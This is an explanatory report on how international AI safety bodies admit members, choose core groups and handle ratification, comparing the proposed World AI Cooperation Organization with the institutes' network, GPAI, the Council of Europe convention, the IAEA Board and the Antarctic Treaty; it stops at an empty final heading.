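# Voluntary Membership in International AI Safety Bodies: Joining, Core Groups and Withdrawal

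## What a voluntary-membership body is

An international AI safety body is an arrangement through which governments work together to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, for instance by testing models, agreeing on standards or warning each other of incidents. Such a body has open membership if any state may join once it accepts the founding terms and no state has to. A large membership meets too seldom to run the body itself, so there is usually both a plenary, which is the meeting of all members, and a core group, a smaller set of members that runs operations between plenaries. In the United Nations, for example, all members have an equal vote in the General Assembly, while the Security Council has fifteen seats and its five permanent members hold vetoes.

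In a closed club, by contrast, the existing members choose who gets in. The G7, a group of rich countries, is the usual example. According to the literature review *International AI Institutions*, which sorts proposals for new AI organisations by type, clubs can often agree on policy faster because their members already more or less share the same views. The drawback is that outsiders had no say in the rules and may work around them. The opposite of a closed club would be a body to which every state must belong, but nothing quite like that exists. The UN comes closest, since almost every state is a member and its Charter requires the organisation to ensure that even non-members respect its principles where this is necessary for peace, but each member chose to join. An open body with a small core is an attempt to combine the UN's breadth with the G7's speed.

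Membership is legally voluntary in almost every international organisation, including some that governments would find it very painful to be outside, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The word "voluntary" therefore does little to distinguish these bodies from others. Organisations differ more in how easy they are to join, what they commit a state to, and what a state loses by staying out. The World Trade Organization is hard to join because, as *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) points out, an applicant has to bring key domestic economic rules into line with the organisation's own. NATO sets political and military conditions, and a state outside it has no claim on the alliance's defence guarantee.

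A state that never joined the agreements against ozone-destroying chemicals would still benefit from the repaired ozone layer. This is the problem of free-riding, in which a state enjoys protection that others provide. In other cases, a state that stays out mostly faces suspicion. Koremenos and colleagues treat refusal to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a strong signal to other states, and observe that governments unwilling to accept its limits have generally stayed out rather than signed and cheated.

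### From Bletchley to Shanghai

The AI bodies of 2026 go back to a summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable models, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests such models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leaders agreed to link these institutes in an international network. The same month the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted a convention on AI with a preamble about extending cooperation to other states that share its values. But the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, and both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year. The network also dropped the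 word in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. China had proposed a global organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). None of them was a G7 or EU member, as the Business Times commentary *Waico* (2026) pointed out. In late September the United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue.

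### Three legal forms

Those three years produced a declaration, a network and a treaty organisation, and "joining" means something different in each.

A treaty organisation is a separate legal entity created by an agreement between states, with its own organs and usually its own staff and budget. The World Health Organization is one, and WAICO is meant to be another. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). A state joins by formally consenting to the treaty and must then meet its obligations, which may include paying dues, submitting reports or complying with decisions. It leaves by giving formal notice, on the terms set by the treaty or general treaty law.

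Strictly speaking, the members of an informal network are agencies rather than states. The network has no founding treaty, and parliaments don't vote on it. An agency joins when the others accept it and it starts taking part, and it leaves by stopping. Its own government can also change it radically while it remains a member. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new mission, and didn't need permission from anyone abroad. Coalitions such as the G7, the G20 and BRICS are similar in having no founding treaty, but their meetings bring together leaders and ministers. *International AI Institutions* places small secretariats with a narrow mandate to support one treaty, such as the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, between formal and informal bodies.

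A declaration open for signature is a text of shared intentions. Signing it creates an expectation but no legal duty, though a government that later does the opposite faces some embarrassment. Signatories have no plenary to attend and nothing to run, so leaving means very little. A government can disown the text or just forget it. Refusing to sign is much more visible than lapsing afterwards, as the American and British refusals in Paris showed.

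Existing policy influences which of these forms a government chooses. *International AI Institutions* records a shift in US policy away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. A treaty organisation for AI would therefore require a kind of commitment that the US has become less willing to make in general.

### Signature, ratification, accession, entry into force

Joining a treaty organisation takes several steps, and news reports often run them together.

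A state first signs the treaty, which in most cases does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not go on to join. Ratification, which some countries call acceptance or approval, is the formal consent to be bound. It normally follows approval at home by a legislature or cabinet, and the state completes it by notifying the depositary, the government or office that keeps the treaty's records. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but a state that never signed takes it in one step, usually after the period for signature has closed. Entry into force is when the obligations begin. A treaty as a whole enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, often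 a minimum number of ratifications, and each later joiner has a separate date.

The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, the founding treaty of a development bank that China initiated, shows all of this. Australia signed on 29 June 2015 and ratified on 10 November. Austria signed the same day and ratified on 3 December. The treaty entered into force for both on 25 December 2015, so Australia had consented six weeks before it was bound. Azerbaijan also signed on 29 June but did not ratify until 24 June 2016, and the treaty bound it from that day. Afghanistan had not signed, and acceded in October 2017. Armenia acceded in September 2025, nearly ten years after the treaty took effect.

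WAICO is at an earlier stage of the same process. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The total later reached 38. China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement, in early November, when the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). No signatory had ratified the agreement for more than three months after the ceremony that the press reported as a founding. Russia was next among the large signatories, and its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement and telling the foreign ministry to notify China, as Vesti.ru reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества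 по ИИ* (2026).

It is less clear when WAICO's treaty takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date when both the agreement and the decree enter into force. That date is reliable only for the decree, because Russia can decide when its own ministries must act, but the organisation's start depends on the terms that all 38 signatories signed.

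### The design variables

Legal form is one choice among several. Koremenos and colleagues start from the premise that states build institutions on purpose, to further their own goals, so that differences in design are not random. They compare institutions along five dimensions:

- Membership: who belongs, and whether the rules are inclusive, as at the UN, or restrictive, as in the G7.
- Scope: which issues the body covers. States sometimes widen the scope to buy agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo the weapons.
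- Centralisation: whether a single entity carries out important tasks. Collecting information is the least intrusive of these, and enforcing rules is near the other end.
- Control: how members take collective decisions, which includes voting weights, vetoes, the election of officials and the sources of money.
- Flexibility: how the rules cope with surprises. An escape clause lets one member deal with a shock while everything else stands. A renegotiation or sunset clause reopens the whole bargain; commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years and then expire.

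An open body with a core group has inclusive membership but unequal control. How centralised the body is remains a separate matter. A secretariat could collect all incident reports worldwide for members with equal votes, while a body whose core group holds vetoes could do almost nothing centrally.

The article relates these choices to the problem that states face. It argues that membership should be more restrictive where each state is strongly tempted to cheat, because cheating is harder to contain in a large group and because a restricted body can keep its benefits from states that do not contribute. Membership should also be more restrictive where governments are unsure of each other's intentions, since demanding entry requirements separate committed states from the rest: "When the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative." Disputes over who gets what are a reason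 for a larger body, because more members make more trades possible. The article also predicts that each member's influence will shrink as numbers grow, and that control will become more unequal as the contributors do.

Advanced AI has all of these features at once. A government may gain by letting its developers cut corners while others hold back, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it intends to keep the agreements it signs. Both are reasons for a small, demanding club. But states also disagree about who will get the benefits and who must accept the limits, which is a reason to let everyone in. The article cannot settle whether an AI body should be small or open. It presents its propositions as conjectures, each of which holds everything else constant, and they need not all be consistent. The conjecture about unequal contributors is the most useful here. It comes close to a prediction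 that an open AI body will develop a core group, provided that the most capable states contribute at all.

Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, raises a more basic objection to the idea that informal bodies have multiplied because the problems states face have changed. He finds this explanation intuitively appealing but "weak and incomplete", and looks instead to states' preferences and power. On that view, the AI institutes' network may be loose mainly because powerful governments would accept nothing tighter, and not because of what AI safety requires. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since Koremenos and colleagues also describe states fighting over design because it affects outcomes. Their example, the Security Council, shows that a core group can be very hard to change once chosen, since Japan and Germany had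 still not managed to reverse their exclusion of 1944–45 more than fifty years later.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

On many issues, a large number of states have a stake but only a few drive events. Koremenos and colleagues give oil, copper and bauxite as examples. Advanced AI is an extreme case. The frontier states, those that host the developers of the most capable models, are now mainly the United States and China.

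Harm from advanced AI can spread beyond the countries that develop it. Malicious users anywhere could use a model for cyberattacks or to design dangerous chemicals, and accidents in high-stakes uses could have consequences worldwide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that because people can use AI products across borders, national regulation may fail to manage the risk even inside the country that regulates. A state with no AI laboratories therefore has good reason to want rules, but almost nothing to regulate at the source. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said of AI, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). That is a strong claim about who ought to decide, but only roughly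 a handful of countries can slow down or inspect a frontier developer.

These few countries are also the ones that need the body least. A frontier state can test its own developers' models and regulate them under its own law, and it may see speed as a geopolitical advantage that it would lose under shared rules. Ho and colleagues expect that advantage to make governments less willing to regulate adequately, and they leave open how an international organisation could induce states to take part. Powerful states can also move an issue to another body, as the countries that generate most patents did when they moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization for better enforcement. So an easy entry procedure mostly attracts states whose membership does little to reduce the danger, and the body can gain many members without gaining any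 influence over a frontier laboratory.

Neither frontier state can get assurance about the other on its own. An accident or a stolen model in one country can hurt the other, whatever domestic rules the affected country has. Ho and colleagues think monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult, but they allow that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. That interest gives Washington and Beijing a reason to talk, but not obviously a reason to include a hundred other governments, and the dialogue they announced in September 2026 is between the two of them.

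## Who may join: admission rules in today's AI bodies

Founders who want an AI body to include more than the frontier states must decide on what terms other states may join. Existing bodies use four admission rules. Some admit any state, some admit only states that share certain political values, some require a technical capability, and some admit only states from one region.

### What each rule asks of a state

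Under an open rule, any state that accepts the founding terms is eligible to join, but entry is rarely automatic. The UN Charter opens membership to all "peace-loving" states, but the General Assembly can admit an applicant only if the Security Council recommends it, so any permanent member can veto an application. Any member of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank can apply to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, whose governors vote on every country that was not a founder.

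An AI body open to "any state" would also leave out Taiwan, unless its founders wrote a clause to include it. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state and it has no seat in the UN, but it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which gives its government influence over one of the main inputs to AI. The World Trade Organization has such a clause and admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

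Under a values rule, an applicant must show commitment to values such as human rights and democracy, and existing members judge whether it has. This makes membership informative in Koremenos and colleagues' sense, because it separates like-minded governments from the rest. But members are judging a state's political system, which is only loosely related to how carefully its AI developers work. In practice, the rule also excludes China, one of the two frontier states.

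A capability rule requires the applicant to bring something useful, such as a public agency that can test models or a domestic industry worth regulating. It is the only rule that selects states by how much they can affect the danger from AI. The United States and China would easily qualify, but most of the countries that an AI accident could harm would not. To them, the membership would look much like the "handful of countries" that Guterres warned about in Shanghai.

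Admitting countries by region is the simplest rule to apply, because governments rarely dispute where a country is. The members often already share a secretariat or a court, so they don't need to create one for AI. But the two frontier states, the United States and China, don't belong to the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the European Union. A regional body's rules can apply to American and Chinese developers only when they do business in its region, as under the EU's AI Act.

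### Fifteen instruments compared

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen AI governance instruments by how they admit members. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they finished their draft in June 2026, a month before any state signed the WAICO agreement. They picked prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of the Global South, and the China-led cluster. The fifteen include a law, a set of principles and several declarations, as well as organisations with members in the ordinary sense.

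For each instrument they read a public founding document and gave a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the emphasis it places on each of seven families of principle. Five of the seven enter a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that the text focuses on rights and safety, and a positive score means that it focuses on sovereignty and development. Breadth is scored from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. A separate formalisation score, from 0 to 5, gives an instrument one point each for a published charter, a permanent secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear definition of who its members are. Three instruments have a fifth entry label, "club", which the description of the method does not explain. The averages in the last column below are calculated from the published scores.

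| Entry rule | Instruments, with orientation score | Average formalisation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Open to any state | WAICO as proposed (+2.0); China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 (+1.5); UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (+1.0); UN panel and Dialogue (0.0) | 2.0 |
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI (−1.0); network of AI safety institutes (−1.0); G7 Hiroshima process (−1.5); Council of Europe convention (−1.5) | 3.5 |
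| Capability | OECD AI principles (−1.0) | 4.0 |
| Region | African Union strategy (+1.5); ASEAN guide (0.0); EU AI Act (−2.0) | 3.0 |
| "Club" | BRICS statement (+2.0); Seoul declaration (−0.5); Bletchley declaration (−1.0) | 1.7 |

All four instruments with a values rule lean towards rights and safety, and none of the open ones does. The paper concludes that WAICO's design combines open membership, no values test and a development agenda, a combination found in no existing multilateral body. It also scores each instrument from 0 to 2 on its attention to the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight Western and like-minded instruments, six scored 0 and none scored 2. Six of the other seven scored 2.

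The gap that WAICO is supposed to fill is narrower than this suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, gets the top mark for development and scores +1.0. China's 2023 initiative, which the authors place in the gap alongside WAICO, scores +1.5. The two differ by half a mark on one principle, so a second reader who judged that principle differently could place UNESCO's recommendation in the gap too. The authors exclude UNESCO because it anchors its development work in human rights. That is a real difference in purpose, but it has nothing to do with who may join.

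The index is also lopsided because three families of principle raise the score and only two lower it. Scores can range from −2 to +3, and a text that fully stressed all five would score +1. The paper concedes that early declarations tend to promise a bit of everything. It codes WAICO from such a declaration, but several of its comparators from negotiated legal texts.

The sample is also small. Guey and colleagues chose fifteen cases by prominence, and they mention an earlier inventory of more than a hundred AI governance bodies. They argue that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership and a mandate to narrow the digital divide, would fall near the middle of their map, but they did not score it. They did all the coding themselves and describe testing agreement between independent coders as a next step.

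Some of the entry labels are also debatable. The scheme classes the network of safety institutes as values-gated, but an applicant also needs an agency with some ability to evaluate AI systems, which is a capability rule. The OECD principles are the only one of the fifteen cases classed as capability-gated, yet countries outside the OECD, including Egypt, have signed up to them. Existing instruments therefore offer hardly any clear example of capability gating, the only entry rule that would select states for their importance to AI risk.

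### WAICO's signatories

Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July 2026, including 12 from Asia and 10 from Africa, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti named all 29. The Asian and African signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria. The other seven are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela in Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University, bringing the total to 37. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave the total as 38 on 9 November without naming the states.

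In June, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, set no political condition for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. Developing countries do dominate the list, the official accounts mention no political condition, and three of the 37 known names (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to GPAI. The predictions were fairly safe, because the team had already seen press reports about which regions China was inviting. The list also includes Kenya, a founding member of the safety institutes' network, and Georgia, which signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, so these governments evidently saw no need to pick a side.

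WAICO seems to have no exclusivity rule. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in July that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties. Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO might become a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree a common position to take elsewhere. They thought the third fitted best and called it "a caucus with an address". The dual memberships fit that reading better than the idea of a rival camp.

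### Which states have ratified

Chinese officials call all 38 signatories "founding members", as foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did in the Xinhua report. However, the Chinese and Russian reports of November name only two countries, China and Russia, that have gone beyond signing and consented to the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November, in a decision that Beijing Daily reproduced. Guo described the approval as a sign of China's commitment to setting up the organisation.

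The small number of approvals is another reason to doubt that WAICO itself begins on 26 November, the date Klerk.ru gives for both the agreement and Russia's decree. Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that the decree was on Russia's official legal portal, and many Russian government decrees take effect once seven full days have passed after publication, which gives the 26th. For WAICO to begin on the same day, its treaty would probably have to require no more than two approvals. A treaty can do that, but the founders of an organisation that calls itself a world body would have had little reason to. If a treaty has no rule on when it takes effect, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first, and WAICO would then be a long way off.

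### What WAICO's members take on

According to CCTV, the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, basic principles, functions, organisational structure, decision-making procedures and membership. The formalisation score of 1 that Guey and colleagues gave WAICO in June is therefore already out of date. A charter, decision rules and a defined membership would bring it to at least 3 on their scale, and it would need a secretariat and a budget for the remaining two points. None of the Chinese, Russian and Kazakh summaries gives a membership fee, the number of ratifications required, the procedure for later accession or the terms for leaving. "Open to any state" is therefore only the host government's description so far. Guo said that China welcomes more members, but existing members may still have a vote on each applicant, as they do at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

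The summaries give more detail about WAICO's work. CCTV listed capacity-building first, through training, technical cooperation and joint research for developing countries, followed by a platform to match countries that need AI products and services with countries that can supply them, and support for the UN's role in AI governance. Interfax, a news agency, cited a Russian government statement that added closer alignment of technical standards, systems that work together across borders, and open-source development. The Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz summarised the draft that Kazakhstan released for public comment before the ceremony, reporting that WAICO would develop common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only.

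A government reading the summaries would conclude that WAICO offers help and requires little of its members. Safety is among the stated aims, but no account mentions testing models, inspecting developers or reporting incidents. CCTV also reported that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's own AI development. The decision-making rules will presumably determine who decides which constraints are unnecessary.

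### Five bodies side by side

WAICO is easier to judge next to the alternatives. The safety institutes' network appears below under the name it has used since December 2025.

| Body | Who may join | What members owe | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Any state, by China's account; 38 signatories, two known approvals | No fee or binding limit in the official summaries | Seat in Shanghai; China keeps the treaty records; still being set up |
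| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government AI institutes or similar offices that the others accept; ten members at launch in 2024 | Nothing in law; joint testing and shared methods in practice | The British institute coordinates |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | States committed to the OECD's AI principles, with the agreement of existing members; 44 countries after a merger with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | No treaty duties; participation in expert projects | A council of members, with an OECD secretariat |
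| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped to draft it; others by invitation | Laws or other measures to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law; regular reports | A conference of the parties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Panel: 40 individual experts. Dialogue: all UN members | Nothing beyond UN membership | The General Assembly appoints the panel; two co-chairs lead the Dialogue's consultations |

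The ten founders of the institutes' network were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included although it had no frontier developers. Guey and colleagues coded the network by values, understandably, since the other nine founders were on good terms with the United States, which hosted the first meeting. But the network had no text defining which values counted, and admission depended on an invitation from the existing members. GPAI does have a written rule. Its founding statement refers to human rights and the democratic values its members share, and a state joins by accepting that description of itself.

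The Council of Europe's convention has the most demanding entry procedure of the five. *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, the Romanian text, states in its preamble that the organisation's aim is closer unity among its members, based in particular on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, took part in the drafting and could sign on the same terms as the European members. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the consent of all existing parties. Because admission depends on these values and any one party can block an applicant, China would have no realistic prospect of joining.

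The UN's scientific panel is made up of experts who serve in a personal capacity, not of member states. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, set up the panel and allows no more than two experts from the same country. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four of the forty seats between them, although they host nearly all the frontier developers. That limit makes sense for a body whose reports are meant to be trusted in every region, but it would be an odd rule for one that had to inspect laboratories. Every UN member is entitled to join the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance, and companies and researchers also take part.

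Several of these bodies also make it easier for governments to join by excluding the hardest subject, military AI. The July 2025 draft of the panel's terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), restricts both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Kazakhstan's summary puts the same limit on WAICO, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. However, an AI race between great powers would be partly military.

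### Breadth against depth

Guey and colleagues describe the choice of admission rule as a bargain in which the Western clubs accept a small membership to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts thin common norms to attract a large one. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth, where depth means how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise do. If all members must follow the same rule, each reluctant state that joins moves the rule closer to what that state can tolerate.

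In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that founders can get deeper cooperation by starting with a small group of the states that most want to cooperate and admitting others over time. An invented example shows why the order of admission could matter. Suppose nine states each prefer a different level of strictness for a safety rule, from 1 to 9. All members must follow the same rule, and they can change it only in small steps, each requiring a two-thirds majority.

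If all nine states start together with no rule, at least six of them support every increase up to level 4. The increases stop there because only five states want more, and five votes are too few. If the three strictest states start alone, they settle on level 8. Once the other six have joined, there are enough votes to relax the rule to level 6, but only five states want to go lower. The same nine states with the same voting rule therefore end up at level 6 instead of 4.

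The advantage depends on the two-thirds requirement, because with a simple majority both routes end at 5. The advantage also depends on the lax states joining a body stricter than they would like, which they will do only if membership gives them something in return.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members adopt the same policy. If each state may choose its own level of commitment, a reluctant state can join with a small commitment and nobody else has to relax theirs. In the example, the strict states would still promise 7, 8 and 9, and a newcomer that promised 1 would add to the total. The Paris climate agreement works roughly like this, since each government sets its own target.

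Adding up commitments makes sense for some AI tasks, such as paying for a shared testing programme or training officials. It makes much less sense for preventing a catastrophe, where the least careful frontier developer may determine the outcome. If one frontier state commits to level 9 and the other to level 1, the average of 5 is a poor measure of how safe anyone is. Gilligan's solution removes the obstacle to a large membership but cannot strengthen an important state's weak commitment.

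The simple trade-off between breadth and depth holds in only one direction across the five bodies. WAICO and the UN's Dialogue are open to all and, as expected, require almost nothing of their members. But the institutes' network was the smallest of the five at its launch, and its members have no legal obligations either. A small membership makes deeper commitments possible, but only if the members want them. The formalisation scores are also inconclusive. Guey and colleagues' four open instruments average 2.0 and the other eleven 2.9, but the difference disappears without the two Chinese entries, because the remaining open instruments average 3.0. In any case, the scores measure institutional features such as a budget and a secretariat, which a body can have without changing what any government does.

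No AI body has really tried the approach that Downs and colleagues recommended. GPAI grew in the right way, from 15 founding members in 2020 to 44 countries four years later. But its founders had agreed on expert projects, not on limits to anyone's conduct, so there were few deep commitments for newcomers to dilute. WAICO instead started large, collecting at least 37 signatures in just over two weeks, with no sign that China sorted applicants by how much they were prepared to do. WAICO resembles the nine states that start together. If some members later want real safety duties, they will need the votes of governments that joined on the understanding that there would be no unnecessary constraints.

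Gilligan's argument has better support, mainly from the Council of Europe's convention. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, it may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. The United States, which had pressed for this latitude during the negotiations, signed in September 2024. Allowing different commitments therefore gained the signature of a frontier state that a uniform rule might well have kept out. But the flexibility covers most of the danger, because private companies develop the most capable models.

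Governments can also vary their commitments by joining several bodies. Kenya can work on model testing with the institutes' network and look to WAICO for training, and Georgia can sign both a human-rights convention and a development agreement. This is convenient for smaller states, but it does less for the relationship between the frontier states, the United States and China, because neither has to accept terms that the other helped to write. Both belong to only one of the five bodies, the UN's Dialogue, which requires nothing of them.

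## How the core group is chosen

After settling who may join, the founders must decide which members form the core group. They can name the states in the founding text, choose the most technically advanced states, have the plenary elect members by region, or choose the states that contribute. Many bodies combine these methods, so some seats can remain with the same states almost permanently while others change every two years.

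### Naming states

The UN Charter lists the five permanent members of the Security Council by name. A state named in a treaty never has to prove that it deserves its place, and nobody can remove it without amending the treaty, which in the UN's case takes the consent of all five. Great powers like this certainty and may not ratify without it.

But a list of named states can go out of date. The Charter still gives seats to the "Republic of China" and the Soviet Union. The General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, but the text stayed the same. A named state may also never join. The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, reserved a permanent Council seat for the United States, which stayed empty because the US Senate rejected the treaty establishing the League.

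The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also once named the states eligible for some minor seats on its core group, the Board of Governors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the Board's negotiating history from the agency's archives. The original 1957 Statute reserved two seats for producers of uranium and similar materials, and listed the four candidates: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Belgium's claim rested largely on mines in the Congo, which became independent three years later. Members abolished the category through an amendment that took effect in 1973. By 1977 Niger was calling it absurd that the regions with the main uranium producers might go unheard on the Board.

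### The most advanced: the IAEA's designated seats

The IAEA's Board now has 35 seats, 13 of which go to states chosen for their technical capability. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. This currently adds three members.

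Designated seats are very stable, although each lasts only a year and a rising nuclear power could in principle displace a declining one at any time. The first Board had ten designated members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. All ten held designated seats in 1973, by which time West Germany and Italy had brought the total to twelve. Mayhew quotes the United States acknowledging in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

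The IAEA Statute does not define "most advanced", and the states most recently admitted under this test are the ones that apply it. In 1956, Egypt objected that countries claiming nuclear superiority should prove it. Politics can also override the test. In 1977, the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa's nuclear industry was well ahead.

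Members have tried several times to replace judgement with measurable criteria. In 1982 Spain proposed designating the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of dividing the seats: by the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power development, research, output of source materials and financial contribution. It reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". A group of experts that began work in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them.

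### Elected seats and the states without a region

The plenary, which the IAEA calls its General Conference, elects the other 22 members for two years, half of them each year. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The Middle East and South Asia share two, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the Far East has one. The other two seats move between regions. A state in one of the 20 regional seats must give it up when its term ends, and cannot stand in the same category again until it has sat out a term.

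The election is often a formality, because each regional group decides in advance whose turn it is. The weakness of this system is that a state can be left without a group. No group has to accept a new member, the IAEA's secretariat does not assign states to regions, and a state without a region cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had no region for more than thirty years. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would compete for the Far East seat, which the Philippines expected to get. After negotiations at the conference, members agreed to let Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan into the Far East group unless somebody objected by November. The IAEA (2025) listed the Philippines among the eleven states elected, and Kazakhstan later joined the group. According to Mayhew, twelve member states still have no region.

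Regional seats can also give a region less representation than its members expected. Some delegations believed that an informal understanding in 1956 had promised Africa and the Middle East two elected seats, but in 1957 the plenary elected only one state from the region. In 1961 it approved an amendment to add seats for the region, but at the same conference it again passed over the African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part with every right except a vote, which some members criticised as "second-class membership".

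### Research as the price of a vote: the Antarctic Treaty

Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, some states belong to the core group by name and others qualify by contributing. Any member of the UN may join the treaty. The twelve original signatories, named in the preamble, have a permanent right to take part in decisions. A state that joins later has the same right only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there", for instance by setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. States with this right are called Consultative Parties.

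*Parties*, a page by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, lists 58 parties, made up of the twelve original ones and 46 that acceded later. The 29 Consultative Parties, exactly half the membership, make the decisions. All 29 attended the meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, along with 15 of the other parties, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

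A contribution test gives outsiders a way in that depends on their own effort. China acceded to the Antarctic Treaty in 1983, opened its first Antarctic station in February 1985 and became a Consultative Party that October. The test also benefits the body, because a government that wants a vote has to fund research. The treaty's wording implies that a state loses its vote if its research stops, but no state ever has. The original twelve members are exempt from this rule. Belgium, one of the twelve, closed its station in 1967 and did not open another until 2009, but kept its vote throughout.

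The main weakness is that the existing Consultative Parties must agree unanimously that an applicant has done enough. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2025) reported that China and Russia have kept blocking Canada, while Ukraine and several Western states have blocked Belarus. No state has gained consultative status since the Czech Republic in 2014. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2026), concludes that legal and scientific criteria still matter but that states use political discretion in applying them. Few people would say that Canada lacks the capacity for polar research, so a test that looks objective can turn into a vote on the applicant's political ties.

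Founders could choose the core group by how much money each government contributes, which is easier to measure than the work it does. The United States argued in 1977 that financial support for the IAEA should be one factor in choosing its Board. But a rich government could then buy a seat without doing any of the work, and the core group would have to decide what to do when a large donor stops paying.

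### Volunteers: the Proliferation Security Initiative

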